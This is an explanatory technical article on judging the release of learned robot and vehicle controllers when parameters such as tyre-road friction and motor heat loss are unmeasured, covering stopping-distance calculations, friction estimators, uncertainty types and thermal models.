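# Deciding whether to release a learned robot or vehicle controller when key physical parameters are unmeasured

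## What a release decision is and why some physical parameters go unmeasured

A learned controller, which robotics researchers usually call a policy, is software that turns sensor readings into commands for motors, brakes or steering, using a rule it learned in training rather than one an engineer wrote. For example, *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) describes walking controllers that take in joint angles, joint speeds and the motion of the body, and send each joint a target position about 50 to 200 times a second. The rule is stored in a small neural network, typically made up of fewer than ten million numbers, hardly any of which means anything by itself.

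Walking robots are commonly trained entirely in simulation. A simulated robot acts, a program scores the result, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the numbers in the controller's neural network to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Training runs for thousands of simulated hours, and falls damage no hardware. Engineers then copy the finished network onto the real machine, often with no further training there. Frey and colleagues credit the success of this approach mainly to two techniques: building a model of the real actuators' measured behaviour into the simulator, and domain randomisation, which means training across many simulated values of an uncertain quantity instead of one. Any remaining difference between the controller's behaviour in simulation and on the physical machine is the sim-to-real gap.

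A simulator, though, needs a value for every physical parameter it models. It cannot compute a footstep without the floor's friction, so someone has to enter a value or a range even if nobody has measured that floor. That input is later part of the case for deploying the machine.

### What someone decides at release

A release decision is the decision to let a given version of a controller operate in stated places and conditions, with or without limits. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, defines the scope of an approval. Each approval covers one configuration of hardware and software, on one vehicle platform, for one use such as ride-hailing. The reviewers also consider the operating conditions, the locations and the size of the deployment. Running fifty cars in a dry city and running five hundred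 in a snowy one are therefore separate decisions, even if the software is identical.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system's makers intend it to operate. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) includes environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions among these conditions. A readiness review has to judge the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all protective measures.

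A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Building a credible case for safety* (Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues) describes it as a company's formal explanation of how it determined that a vehicle is safe enough for public roads with no human driver. Regulators have taken up the idea. A UN forum approved global rules for driverless vehicles in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The law firm Sidley had earlier identified the safety case as the organising mechanism of the draft rules (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

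Developers write such arguments partly because they seldom have anything stronger. Frey and colleagues call the verification and certification of legged-robot controllers an open problem. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, point out that mathematical guarantees, where they exist, can only come from the assumptions in the problem statement. A robust controller, for instance, is guaranteed to be stable under every disturbance within a bound that the designer fixed in advance. Someone still has to check whether real disturbances stay within that bound.

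### One controller, three stopping distances

A vehicle travels at speed v and something appears ahead. During the reaction time t the vehicle does not slow down, so it covers v·t. Then it brakes. The tyres can push against the road with a horizontal force of at most µ times the vertical load, where µ is the peak friction coefficient, the largest ratio of horizontal to vertical force that the contact can carry. On a flat road the load is the weight, m·g. The hardest possible deceleration is therefore µmg/m, which is µg, and the mass drops out. A vehicle that slows at a constant rate a needs v²/(2a) to stop, so the total distance is

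d = v·t + v²/(2µg)

At v = 10 m/s (36 km/h), with t = 0.5 s and g = 9.81 m/s², the vehicle travels 5 m during the reaction time on any surface, then about 5.1 m divided by µ while braking. Very roughly, µ is 0.8 on a dry road, 0.3 on packed snow and 0.1 on ice.

| Peak friction µ | Reaction | Braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 m | 6.4 m | about 11 m |
| 0.3 | 5 m | 17.0 m | about 22 m |
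| 0.1 | 5 m | 51.0 m | about 56 m |

Suppose the release test requires the vehicle to stop within 30 m. The controller passes at a friction coefficient of 0.8, with 19 m to spare, and also passes at 0.3. At 0.1 it fails, and the vehicle is still moving at about 7 m/s when it reaches the 30 m mark. The software, speed and reaction time are the same in all three rows, so whether the controller passes depends on the friction coefficient, which nobody measured.

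These distances are also best cases, because the formula holds only if the brakes keep the tyres exactly at peak grip from the first instant. Stopping distance is inversely proportional to µ, so the same error in µ matters far more on slippery roads. Assuming µ is 0.8 when it is really 0.7 underestimates the stopping distance by less than a metre, while assuming it is 0.2 when it is really 0.1 underestimates the distance by more than 25 m.

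A human driver on ice has the same tyres and the same 51 m braking distance, which matters because the legal standard is comparative. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that the EU regulation and UN Regulation 157 (on automated lane keeping) both treat safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, with human driving as the baseline. The European Commission's 2022 text, since amended, defined unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the operational design domain.

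But drivers who see frost slow down, and at 5 m/s the stopping distance on µ = 0.1 is only about 15 m. The regulation lists road surface condition and adverse weather among the circumstances in which a system may need to restrict its speed. A controller can only do this if it, or someone supervising it, can tell that the road is slippery. An ODD doesn't guarantee grip, because people write ODDs in terms they can check, such as "no snow", and a road with a patch of wet leaves or spilt diesel can still meet that condition.

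### Why nobody has the number

Some quantities have no sensor that reads them directly. One is joint friction, the drag inside a robot's joints. Encoders measure the joint angles and the motor current gives a decent approximation of the torque, but engineers have to infer the friction from how the joint moves. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), a two-legged robot named Bolt collapsed immediately on deployment unless the simulation included an accurate model of joint friction. Heat loss from a motor to the air has no direct sensor either. A thermometer on the motor measures its temperature but not how fast heat leaves it.

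Peak friction is also hard to measure because it appears only near the limit of operation. A force sensor in a robot's foot can measure the horizontal and vertical forces on the ground, and their ratio is the friction in use. The peak is the highest ratio the contact can sustain. A car braking gently, at 2 m/s², uses a ratio of about 0.2, so its data are consistent with a peak of either 0.3 or 0.8. Observing the peak directly requires loading the contact until it slides, which few operators are willing to do in traffic.

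Other parameters change with place, weather and wear. A team can carefully measure the friction of a test track, but rain will change it. Friction also differs on the next street, which has a different surface, and it changes as a fleet's tyres wear. Even an accurate measurement therefore applies only to the conditions under which it was made.

A parameter can also have the wrong value in the simulator even when it is easy to measure, such as an object's weight. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) compares robot-arm policies in simulation and on hardware, and all of them did better in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. On tasks that involved putting an object in a bin, one policy succeeded in nine of nine simulated episodes and three of nine real ones. *SO-101 Bench* attributes the low real-world scores on these tasks largely to the real plastic bin, which was far lighter than the simulated one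 and so moved more easily.

### Measured, estimated, assumed

A careful measurement and a guess look the same once they are entered into a simulator. In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, to walk without overheating its motors. Their work includes parameter values ranging from careful measurements to guesses.

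A sensor accurate to ±0.2 °C recorded the surrounding air temperature, so that value is measured. The coefficient that links torque to motor heating is an estimate, calculated from electrical measurements with a model, because motor temperatures alone cannot determine the scale of the thermal parameters. The payload was assumed to lie between 0 and 5 kg, and training drew loads from that range. The air temperature during training was assumed to be 30 °C.

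These practices are reasonable, but they leave a gap when somebody wants to send such a robot out on a summer patrol. Ségas and colleagues ran their experiments indoors to keep wind and direct sun out of the data. An argument for releasing the robot outdoors would therefore depend on a premise such as "in the yard, the motors shed heat at least as well as they did in the hall". That premise is unvalidated because no measurement from the yard supports it.

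An unvalidated premise may still be true. Wind would make this one more likely to hold, and strong sun would make it less likely. Ségas and colleagues mention an earlier team that had to slow its robot during summer trials to keep the front-leg motors from overheating, so this is a plausible concern. For the release decision, the reading from the hall counts as a measurement only in the hall, and using the same number for the yard is an assumption.

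### Two ways of not knowing, and why simulation cures neither

"We don't know the friction" can mean two different things. The friction may vary, as when one stretch of road is polished and the next has gravel on it. Even with a complete record of the past, the friction on tomorrow's stretch would depend partly on chance. This is called aleatory uncertainty. Alternatively, the road may have a definite friction that nobody knows. This is called epistemic uncertainty, and a measurement can reduce it.

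Brunke and colleagues use a notation that helps to keep the two apart. They write the next state of a robot as

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ)

where x is the state, u the command and w a random disturbance. They then split f into a part that the engineer knows beforehand and an unknown part that has to come from data. The disturbance w corresponds to aleatory uncertainty and the unknown part of f to epistemic uncertainty. Real cases mix them. Friction over a winter varies from day to day, and a developer who has never recorded a winter there does not know the pattern of the variation either.

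A machine has to withstand variation, whereas ignorance is a reason to measure or to avoid the conditions that are poorly known. *Task-Conditioned Uncertainty Costmaps for Legged Locomotion* (2026) uses avoidance in planning routes for a walking robot, penalizing a route more where the prediction of future footholds has more epistemic uncertainty.

Running more simulations adds no information about the real road and does not change how much it varies. Suppose the simulator in the 30 m test draws µ at random between 0.3 and 0.9. The worst possible draw gives a stopping distance of 22 m, so the controller passes every time, whether there are a hundred runs or a million. The extra runs reduce only the sampling error, which is the difference between the failure rate observed so far and the rate the same simulator would produce in the long run.

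The developer can still lower µ in simulation until the controller begins to fail the 30 m test, which happens at about 0.2. This replaces a vague worry about grip with the premise that peak friction on this route is above 0.2, which someone can check by measurement.

The check needs data from the place of use. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) describes a method that tests each controller trained in simulation against recordings from the production environment before it goes into service there. The quality of the simulator affects how much production data the method needs, but not the safety guarantee. However, the recordings have to come from a controller that is already operating safely in that environment, and for a first release there may not be one.

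### When an assumption travels with the skill

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a review of safety in robotic manipulation, that the move from simulation to hardware should be judged on evidence of safety as well as performance. They observe that a policy that still succeeds at its task on hardware may also carry over an invalid safety assumption from simulation. It may place objects accurately while exceeding a force limit, or avoid collisions with no margin left for recovery. When a robot touches objects, small discrepancies in friction can make a correct action physically hazardous.

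In the braking example, suppose training never included a µ below 0.5. At 10 m/s the vehicle then needs about 15 m to stop, and a controller rewarded for brisk driving may well learn to take blind bends at that speed with 16 m of road in view. This works on dry tarmac, but it relies on µ being at least 0.5. Each uneventful dry trip improves the controller's record without testing that assumption, which fails at the first blind bend covered in packed snow, where the vehicle needs 22 m to stop. A reviewer could at least have searched the code of a hand-written controller for the friction constant, but a trained network has no line of code that states it.

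Kim and colleagues base their case on a survey of other people's work. Two hardware comparisons from the same year lend it some support, though both concern robot arms and neither isolates friction. In *OopsieVerse* (2026), an arm shelved a cereal box and poured water using policies trained in simulation. The policy trained without regard to damage completed the task in 70% of its 20 trials, but did so without visible damage, spills or unsafe contact in only 5%. A policy trained on episodes filtered for damage had a similar completion rate (75%), but completed the task safely in 65% of trials. Twenty trials is a small sample, but a 60-point gap in safe completion is unlikely to be due to chance.

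*MANIGUARD* (2026) compares three policies in four matched settings, with 30 runs of each of the twelve policy-setting pairs in simulation and 30 on a physical arm. Across the pairs, task success rates in simulation and on the arm correlated at 0.91, while safety violation rates correlated at 0.09. With only twelve points, the true correlation for violations could still be moderate. A developer could have learned from the simulator what kinds of accident to expect, but not how often to expect them. For example, one policy knocked over an object before opening a drawer, both in simulation and on the arm.

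## What driving data can reveal about friction

When a simulator's friction value is an assumption, developers can try to replace it with an estimate from road data. Automated vehicles already log wheel speeds and accelerations, and usually camera images. But these logs are of limited use for estimating friction, because ordinary driving almost never comes near the limit of grip.

### Friction used and friction available

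Koskinen (2010), in *Sensor Data Fusion Based Estimation of Tyre-Road Friction to Enhance Collision Avoidance*, defines friction used as the current ratio of horizontal to vertical tyre force, and friction available as the difference between that ratio and its maximum. On a flat road, friction used is roughly the vehicle's acceleration divided by g, so an accelerometer measures it almost directly. A car braking at 2.5 m/s² uses about 0.25. That leaves 0.55 on dry asphalt with a peak of 0.8, and only 0.05 on packed snow with a peak of 0.3.

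(Many engineers write "available friction" when they mean the peak itself. An "available friction of 0.3" on a data sheet could be either, so it is worth checking.)

Wind, bumps and the pitching of the car all disturb the measurement of friction used, but these errors are small compared with the uncertainty about the peak. Friction used is a lower bound on the peak, which matters a great deal for a release argument. If a car has just braked at 2.5 m/s² on a flat road, the peak friction coefficient there was at least 0.25, and that conclusion requires no theory of tyres. Claiming a higher peak requires extrapolation, and the estimators below differ mainly in how they extrapolate.

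### The slip curve

A tyre produces braking force only when it turns slightly slower than the road passes beneath it. The slip ratio measures this difference:

κ = (wheel speed − vehicle speed) / vehicle speed

Here "wheel speed" means the speed of the tyre's circumference. If the car moves at 10 m/s and the circumference at 9.9 m/s, the slip is 1% (strictly −0.01, but the sign only distinguishes braking from accelerating). A locked wheel has 100% slip. Koskinen compares the tyre to a brush pushed along a surface. The force rises as the bristles bend, until the bristles begin to slide. A car tyre's force typically peaks at around 10 to 15% slip and then falls.

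The usual equation for this curve is an empirical one that engineers call the Magic Formula. Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *High-Slip-Ratio Control for Peak Tire–Road Friction Estimation Using Automated Vehicles*, simplify it by fixing one of its four parameters, which they found to have little influence on the height or position of the peak. Written for the friction coefficient, their version is

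µ(κ) = D · sin(C · arctan(arctan(Bκ)))

D is the peak friction coefficient, C is a shape factor that usually lies between 1.9 and 2.3, and B determines how early the peak occurs. The sine reaches its maximum when its argument is π/2, so the peak is at κ = tan(tan(π/(2C)))/B, or about 1.56/B when C = 2.

At very small slip, both arctangents are nearly equal to their arguments, and the formula reduces to µ ≈ B·C·D·κ, a straight line through the origin with slope B·C·D. Data from this part of the curve determine this product but not its individual factors, so they can't distinguish a low peak at smaller slip from a high peak at larger slip. This is an identifiability problem, meaning that the data leave several values of a parameter equally possible.

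Take two invented roads, both with C = 2. Road A has a peak of 0.8 and B = 13. Road B has a peak of 0.4 and B = 26. The formula then gives the following friction at each level of slip:

| Slip | Road A (peak 0.8) | Road B (peak 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 2% | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| 12% | 0.80 | 0.39 |

At 1% slip the car is braking at about 2 m/s², and the braking force on the two roads differs by only 0.01 of the car's weight, the same as the effect of a 1% gradient. The difference becomes obvious at around 2% slip, but by then the car on road B is using more than three quarters of the available grip. Liang and colleagues note that most driving stays below 5% slip.

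This pair was chosen as a difficult case. If a slippery road lowered D and changed nothing else, the initial slope would fall in proportion, and gentle driving would reveal the peak. Real surfaces probably lie somewhere between these two cases, and a whole family of estimators depends on how reliably the slope indicates the peak.

### Estimating the peak from the slope

The slip-slope method assumes that slippery roads have a shallower initial slope. Kamat (2025), in *Development and validation of a friction estimation model for collision avoidance manoeuvres*, a master's thesis carried out at the truck maker Scania, implements a version of it. The inputs are the wheel speeds, the vehicle speed, the load on each axle and the total longitudinal force. At low slip the model is

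F = k · (α·N_f·s_f + N_r·s_r)

where N and s are the load and slip at the front and rear axles and k is the slope. The switch α is 1 under braking and 0 under acceleration, because only the truck's rear wheels drive it.

An algorithm called recursive least squares updates k with every new reading, without refitting the whole log. Suppose the current estimate is k = 20 and the slip is 1% on both axles under braking. The model predicts a friction used of 0.20, but the measured value is 0.18. A k of 18 would fit this reading exactly. The algorithm moves the estimate only part of the way, say to 19.8, depending on how much the slip in this reading reveals about k and how certain the old estimate was. A "forgetting factor" slightly below 1 gives old readings less weight, so the estimate can adapt when the truck moves onto a new surface.

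The slope still has to be converted into an estimate of peak friction. Kamat describes earlier work that used a straight-line formula with constants taken from test runs, and other work that sorted slopes into classes. Both conversions depend on the tyre, so a fleet that changes tyre brand may get a different friction estimate on an unchanged road. Noise also makes the slope harder to measure at low slip. At 10 m/s and 1% slip, the wheel and vehicle speeds differ by only 0.1 m/s, so an error of 0.05 m/s in either one changes the computed slip by half.

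At high slip, Kamat's estimator stops using the slope and calculates µ from F = µN, as the ratio of the measured forces. On logs from a Scania tractor unit on dry roads, its estimate settled at about 0.74 within a few seconds every time. When braking to a standstill from 72 km/h, the real truck stopped 0.2 m beyond the simulated point. This is good agreement, but the logs included hard braking, during which the method measures the friction limit instead of inferring it. The result is therefore little evidence of what the estimator would report after an hour of gentle driving on a wet motorway. Still, according to Kamat, the only friction estimator on the market, from NIRA Dynamics, works on the same principle.

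### Judging a road by its looks and the weather

A camera or infrared sensor can sense the road surface before the tyres reach it, which no slip-based method can do. Koskinen's prototype, a passenger car built in a European project, used an infrared sensor and a polarisation camera to detect water, snow and ice. Its software used these readings to classify the road and assigned each class a typical friction value, such as 0.85 for dry asphalt. Weather services work similarly at a coarser scale, using temperature and humidity. Kamat also describes road authorities that collect reports of anti-lock brakes activating and warn other vehicles in the area.

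Even a perfect classification of the road surface leaves a wide range of possible friction coefficients. Koskinen gives 0.5 to 0.9 for wet asphalt at low speed and 0.05 to 0.25 for most kinds of ice. On snow, the coefficient is roughly 0.4 with winter tyres and 0.25 with summer tyres, and a camera pointed at the road does not show which tyres the car has. The prototype also could not distinguish snow on ice from snow on asphalt.

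A worse case turned up in summer tests at Aachen, where the team drove on a watered plastic cover with an expected friction of about 0.3. The sensor readings did not differ from those of ordinary wet asphalt. The prototype learned by pairing sensor readings with friction measured in harder manoeuvres, and this lowered the estimate, but only once the car was already on the plastic. Human drivers rely on much the same visual cues, and Koskinen cites a Finnish field study in which they drove only 3 to 7 km/h slower on icy roads than in good conditions.

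Koskinen combined the environmental sensors with measurements of the car's motion, which also had limits. The algorithms based on cornering gave a valid estimate only when sideways acceleration exceeded 3 m/s². One of them could recognise ice with a peak friction coefficient of 0.2 when the car was using 0.15, which is again three quarters of the available grip.

The combined system gave an estimate for about 90% of driving time, and the estimate was then mostly within 0.2 of reference values from braking tests. This was a real achievement for 2010, since it covered dry, wet, snowy and icy asphalt, though mainly on test tracks. An error of 0.2 hardly matters on dry asphalt, but it matters a lot on ice. If the true peak is 0.1, an estimate of 0.3 still counts as a success, yet in the earlier stopping example it gives a braking distance of 17 m when the actual distance is 51 m. During the other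 10% of driving time, when no new estimate was possible, the software lowered a separate validity score but went on outputting the last friction value, even after the score had reached zero. The friction column of such a log therefore has a number in every row, including rows with no current estimate.

Coarse friction estimates can still be useful. Koskinen simulated an emergency braking system on a road with a peak friction coefficient of 0.4. When the system wrongly assumed 1.0, it braked too late, and its reduction in collision energy fell by 43% on average. An estimate within 0.2 of the true value would have removed much of the error in the assumed friction.

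Later work has not clearly improved on these figures. *A Method for Obtaining Reference Friction Values* (Hjort, Bruzelius and colleagues, 2024) reports that estimators built on physical models give correct values only at isolated points and under special conditions. Machine-learning estimators could fill the gaps, but they need examples with known friction, which the paper describes as sparse. Liang and colleagues add that everyday driving data contain few examples near the peak. A network trained on such data has to extrapolate, as a formula does, and is harder for an engineer to inspect. Both the Scania tests and the 2026 road tests described next took place on dry surfaces, so neither shows an improvement on ice or snow.

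### Driving to the peak on purpose

If gentle driving cannot reveal peak friction, a vehicle can brake and accelerate harder. Passengers would object, so Liang and colleagues propose that automated vehicles do this when they are empty. The vehicle alternates between strong acceleration and strong braking. Afterwards, software fits the simplified Magic Formula to the measured forces.

The difficulty is doing this in traffic. The controller plans a sequence of accelerations a₁, a₂ and so on that minimises

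Σ [ e(aₜ) − λ(aₜ − aₜ₋₁)² ]

The function e(a) is the expected error of the friction estimate at acceleration a, and it falls as the manoeuvre becomes harder. The second term rewards changes in acceleration, so the plan favours oscillation over sustained acceleration. Several constraints keep the plan safe. The test vehicle must stay behind the vehicle ahead even if that vehicle brakes at its maximum rate until it stops. The vehicle behind, which the controller models with a standard car-following formula, must never have to brake harder than a set limit. The test vehicle's own acceleration must stay within fixed limits.

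That last constraint assumes that the test vehicle can brake at its fixed maximum rate, which it can't do on ice. If the whole road is icy, the vehicle ahead also takes longer to stop, which helps, but a patch of ice under the test vehicle alone offers no such help. The "worst case" in the formulation therefore covers what other drivers might do but not low friction, so the safety of the test depends partly on the friction it is meant to measure.

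To obtain e(a), the team first had a person drive the vehicle with exaggerated manoeuvres. The software produced a separate estimate of the peak at each moment and sorted these estimates by slip into bins 0.01 wide, from 0.01 to 0.3. The mean squared error in each bin splits into two parts:

error = (scatter of the estimates around their own mean) + (distance from that mean to the true peak)²

Combining several passes over the same spot reduces scatter but leaves any bias common to all of them unchanged. Liang and colleagues weight each pass by the inverse of its variance, so four passes that each have a standard deviation of 0.1 give a combined estimate with a standard deviation of 0.05.

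A plausible source of such a bias is that the method holds B fixed, which assumes that the peak comes at about the same slip on every road. Hjort and colleagues measured a marked peak at low slip on ice and rather flat curves on snow, so the assumption is at best approximate. Suppose the software uses B = 13 and C = 2, the correct values for road A in the table, while the vehicle drives on road B, where the true peak is 0.4. The software would compute a peak of 0.75 from a reading at 1% slip, 0.65 at 2%, 0.46 at 5% and 0.39 at 12%. Hard manoeuvres therefore largely remove the error, but gentle ones, however often the vehicle repeats them, would give an estimate of 0.75, nearly twice the true peak, with little reported uncertainty.

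*Roadway Friction Screening and Measurement with Automated Vehicle Telematics and Control* (Li, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), the fuller report on the same project, gives the settings of the traffic simulation. The test vehicle started at 10 m/s with a 10 m gap, the controller updated ten times a second, and the vehicle ahead braked as hard as it could. All three vehicles stayed apart, and the test vehicle's acceleration oscillated at first and then settled.

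The road tests took place on dry concrete in Fitchburg, Wisconsin, with a virtual vehicle in place of the one ahead. Repeated runs gave consistent friction estimates along the road, which is evidence of repeatability, though weaker braking or acceleration could increase the scatter. Neither publication compares the road estimates with an independent friction measurement, so their accuracy remains unknown. Li and colleagues report a root-mean-square error of 0.0303, but this measures how closely a bell-shaped curve fitted the relation between acceleration and squared estimation error, not the error in the friction estimates.

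Li and colleagues also simulated the road network of Champaign County, Illinois, to find out how much a few test vehicles would add to data from ordinary cars. They measured the error in predicted crash rates, which depend on friction. Ordinary cars alone cut this error by 30% in the first half hour, then progress slowed. Adding two automated test vehicles achieved the same reduction 15 minutes sooner, and after three hours the error was 35% lower than without them. On one stretch of interstate, the error barely changed after ten ordinary cars had passed, but a single pass by a test vehicle then cut it from about 25 to 6 crashes per hundred million vehicle miles. The early friction estimates there had been too high, which is the dangerous direction. The roads were simulated and their friction was drawn at random, so the result shows only how fast uncertainty shrinks when the test vehicles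 work as intended.

### Why the reference value is hard to get

Checking any of these estimators requires a friction value to compare its output with. The best and simplest way to get one is to brake as hard as possible with the anti-lock system working and compute friction from the deceleration. Hjort and colleagues, from the Swedish road research institute VTI, Chalmers University and Volvo Cars, note that this works on a test track with a large uniform surface. On real roads, the surface may change from one metre to the next, and bends and other traffic usually make a full braking test impossible.

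Road authorities use special trailers instead. The one in the Swedish study presses two small test wheels onto the road and brakes them to a fixed 20% slip. It can measure friction continuously in traffic, but only for its own standard tyre under its own load. Hjort and colleagues therefore tried to estimate a Volvo XC60's friction from the trailer readings. On snow and ice tracks in northern Sweden, they drove the trailer, the car and a second device that records complete slip curves, each in its own wheel path. They compared only measurements made within five minutes of one another.

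The conversion from trailer readings to tyre grip depended on the tyre and the surface. For a Nordic winter tyre, the trailer read too low on very slippery ice and on packed snow, and about right on ice with intermediate grip. For a European winter tyre, which grips slippery ice less well, the readings were also close on very slippery ice. On one ice track with a layer of frost, the trailer read very high and clearly overstated the European tyre's grip. Above a trailer reading of 0.3, snow and ice needed separate conversions, so the user has to know which surface the trailer is on. Driving the trailer in a gentle slalom lowered its readings by about 10%.

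Even with perfect instruments, a developer would have to choose whether the true value is the peak of the slip curve or the friction a car achieves when braking. From earlier tests of more than 40 tyres on hard-packed snow, Hjort and colleagues found that a full anti-lock stop achieves about 85% of the peak. If the peak is 0.30, the car brakes as though it were about 0.26. A developer who validates an estimator against braking tests and then enters its output into a simulator as the peak will therefore understate the peak, which errs on the safe side. Entering a true peak as achievable braking would overstate how hard the car can brake.

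### Feet and grippers

The problem is harder for a robot's foot, because there is no rolling wheel whose speed would show a few per cent of slip in advance. A gripper can test the limit more safely because a slip usually does less harm. If two fingers each press with 10 N on an object that weighs 2 N, the friction used is 2/(2 × 10), or 0.1, and the peak could be anything above that. If the robot loosens its grip and the object begins to slide at 2.5 N per finger, the peak is about 0.4. Measuring the peak directly in this way risks dropping the object, whereas a car would risk a crash. Walking robots fall in between, since some can test a foothold with one leg while the others carry the weight.

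### What an estimate says about a road nobody has driven

Suppose a reviewer must judge whether peak friction on a new delivery route is at least 0.3, and the developer presents a friction map of the neighbouring district with values around 0.7. Kamat notes that most estimators output a single number, so the reviewer would first have to ask how hard the vehicles braked. If they never exceeded 2 m/s², the logs show only that the mapped roads could provide friction of about 0.2, and the rest of the 0.7 estimate came from a tyre model.

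The map's averaging can also hide short slippery patches. Li and colleagues treat each road segment as uniform, and their segments take about two minutes to drive at 30 to 35 mph, so each is roughly a mile long. Averaging over many vehicles gives a precise mean for the segment, but a ten-metre patch of ice, the kind of hazard the premise is about, hardly changes it. A narrow error bar on the mean therefore doesn't show how low friction falls at the worst spot.

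Applying any of this to the new route requires assuming that its surface, weather and tyres resemble those on the map. Koskinen warns that even on snow and ice, where the wheels slip often enough to give accurate measurements, there is no proof that the value holds for the road just ahead. The reviewer has even less reason to assume that it holds on another street or in another season. The map can make 0.3 plausible and help the reviewer decide where to look first, but it does not validate the premise.

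Validating it does not require finding the peak. If a vehicle brakes at 3 m/s² on the flat without losing grip, the available friction coefficient there is at least about 0.3. This is firm braking but far from an emergency stop, and the conclusion doesn't depend on a slip curve or an assumed value of B. A safety driver could run this test along the new route, at low speed with nobody close behind, focusing on shaded bends, bridges and painted surfaces. The result would hold only for the spots tested, the tyres used and that day's weather, so a release that covers January would need another test in January.

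## What motor data can reveal about heat

Heat is in some ways easier to study than friction. A walking robot's motors usually contain temperature sensors, so its logs show how close each motor is to its temperature limit, and a motor typically takes minutes to reach it. But a logged temperature depends on how much heat the motor produced, how much the metal stored and how much escaped. A developer has to separate these three effects to predict how hot the motor will get on a hotter day or under a heavier load.

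### One motor, one temperature

The simplest model treats a motor as a single lump of metal at one temperature:

C·dT/dt = k·τ² − G·(T − Tₐ)

T is the motor temperature and Tₐ is the air temperature. C is the heat capacity, the energy in joules that warms the motor by one degree. The torque is τ, and k converts squared torque into watts of heat. Torque is roughly proportional to current, and the heat produced in a wire is proportional to the square of the current, so doubling the torque produces about four times the heat. G is the thermal conductance, the number of watts that escape to the air for each degree the motor is hotter than the air.

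The motor stops warming when it loses heat as fast as it produces it. Setting dT/dt to zero gives the final temperature:

T_final = Tₐ + k·τ²/G

A motor with C = 400 J/K, k = 0.5 W/(N·m)² and G = 0.2 W/K that holds a steady torque of 4 N·m produces 8 W of heat and eventually settles 40 °C above the air temperature. The remaining temperature difference shrinks by about 63% every C/G seconds, which here is 2,000 seconds, or 33 minutes. The heat capacity C affects how long the motor takes to warm up but not its final temperature.

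Engineers call this a lumped thermal model and extend it by linking several lumps. In *Physics-constrained identification of graph-based thermal networks for spacecraft digital twins*, Sosta, Ciancarelli and colleagues (2026) describe the general form as a network of nodes, each with one temperature and one heat capacity, with conductances linking neighbouring nodes. They warn against reading the fitted coefficients as exact physical properties, because one conductance may combine the effects of shape, material and contact between parts.

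Part of a motor's winding may be hotter than the logged temperature, which is measured where the sensor sits. Legged robots mostly use permanent magnet synchronous motors, and *Parallelizable Complex Neural Dynamics Models for PMSM Temperature Estimation with Hardware Acceleration* (2025) notes that engineers can hardly fit sensors in the critical areas of such motors without affecting performance.

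### Why a temperature log cannot fix the scale

Suppose a developer has a log of torque, motor temperature and air temperature, and fits C, k and G to it. Now double all three, to 800, 1 and 0.4. The motor in the model produces 16 W instead of 8 W, but it also loses heat twice as fast and needs twice as much energy per degree. It still settles 40 °C above the air, and C/G is still 2,000 seconds. Any other factor s gives the same result, because it multiplies every term and cancels:

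s·C·dT/dt = s·k·τ² − s·G·(T − Tₐ)

No matter how long and accurate the log is, it can determine only the ratios k/C and G/C. Radecki and Hencey describe the same ambiguity for rooms in *Online Model Estimation for Predictive Thermal Control of Buildings* (2016). Temperature histories give a time constant, but separating thermal resistance from heat capacity also requires knowing the heat flow. Spacecraft engineers usually know it because, as Sosta and colleagues note, telemetry records the power of heaters and electronics.

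The ratios are enough for many purposes. *Olaf* (Müller, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes a walking robot version of the Disney snowman. The robot's neck motor kept overheating under its heavy head. The team fitted only the two ratios and an "ambient" temperature to 20 minutes of data, and the model predicted temperatures over ten minutes of unseen data with a mean error of 1.87 °C.

The scale matters when something other than the motor's own current heats the motor. If sunshine adds 2 W to the motor in the example, its final temperature rises by 2/G, which is 10 °C for the first set of values and 5 °C for the doubled set, although both sets fit the log equally well.

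Constant heat causes a second ambiguity. If nearby electronics release P₀ watts all the time, the model behaves exactly as if the air were P₀/G degrees warmer. Müller and colleagues fitted an ambient temperature of 43.94 °C, which is unlikely to be the temperature of the room. It may reflect warm air under the robot's costume, constant heat from electronics, or both. The fitted value still works for predictions in the same surroundings, but replacing it with a forecast air temperature would make the predictions unreliable.

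### The thermal network of the Go2

Ségas and colleagues used electrical measurements to resolve the scale ambiguity in their thermal model of the Unitree Go2. The model is a network of 13 nodes, one for each of the robot's twelve leg motors and one for the torso, which has no sensor in the model. Each motor receives heat from its current, friction in the joint and its own idle electronics. It loses heat to the air, some of its neighbours and the torso, and it loses more to the air as the robot walks faster. The strongest link joins each calf motor to the thigh motor beside it. At 0.335 W/K, it carries almost twice as much heat per degree as either motor loses to still air (0.18 W/K). Removing this link made the model's predictions much worse.

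The network has 22 parameters, and three of them come from an electrical power balance. All the power that the robot draws has to go somewhere:

power drawn = idle power + Σ k·τ²·(1 + α·(T − 25 °C)) + Σ τ·(joint speed)

The first sum, over the twelve motors, is the heat from their currents. The bracket corrects for the fact that copper's resistance rises by about 0.39% per degree, which is the value of α. The second sum is mechanical work. (The full equation also corrects for the calf motors' extra gearing.)

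When the robot lies on a stand with its motors slack, both sums are practically zero, so the voltage and current give the idle power, which was 44 W. The team then subtracted the idle power and the mechanical work from the electrical power used while the robot stood and walked, and plotted the remainder against squared torque. The slope gave k = 0.494 W/(N·m)². This rules out doubling every parameter, because the model would then predict twice as much heat from the currents as the robot had the electrical power to produce. The other 19 parameters came from fitting the motor temperatures.

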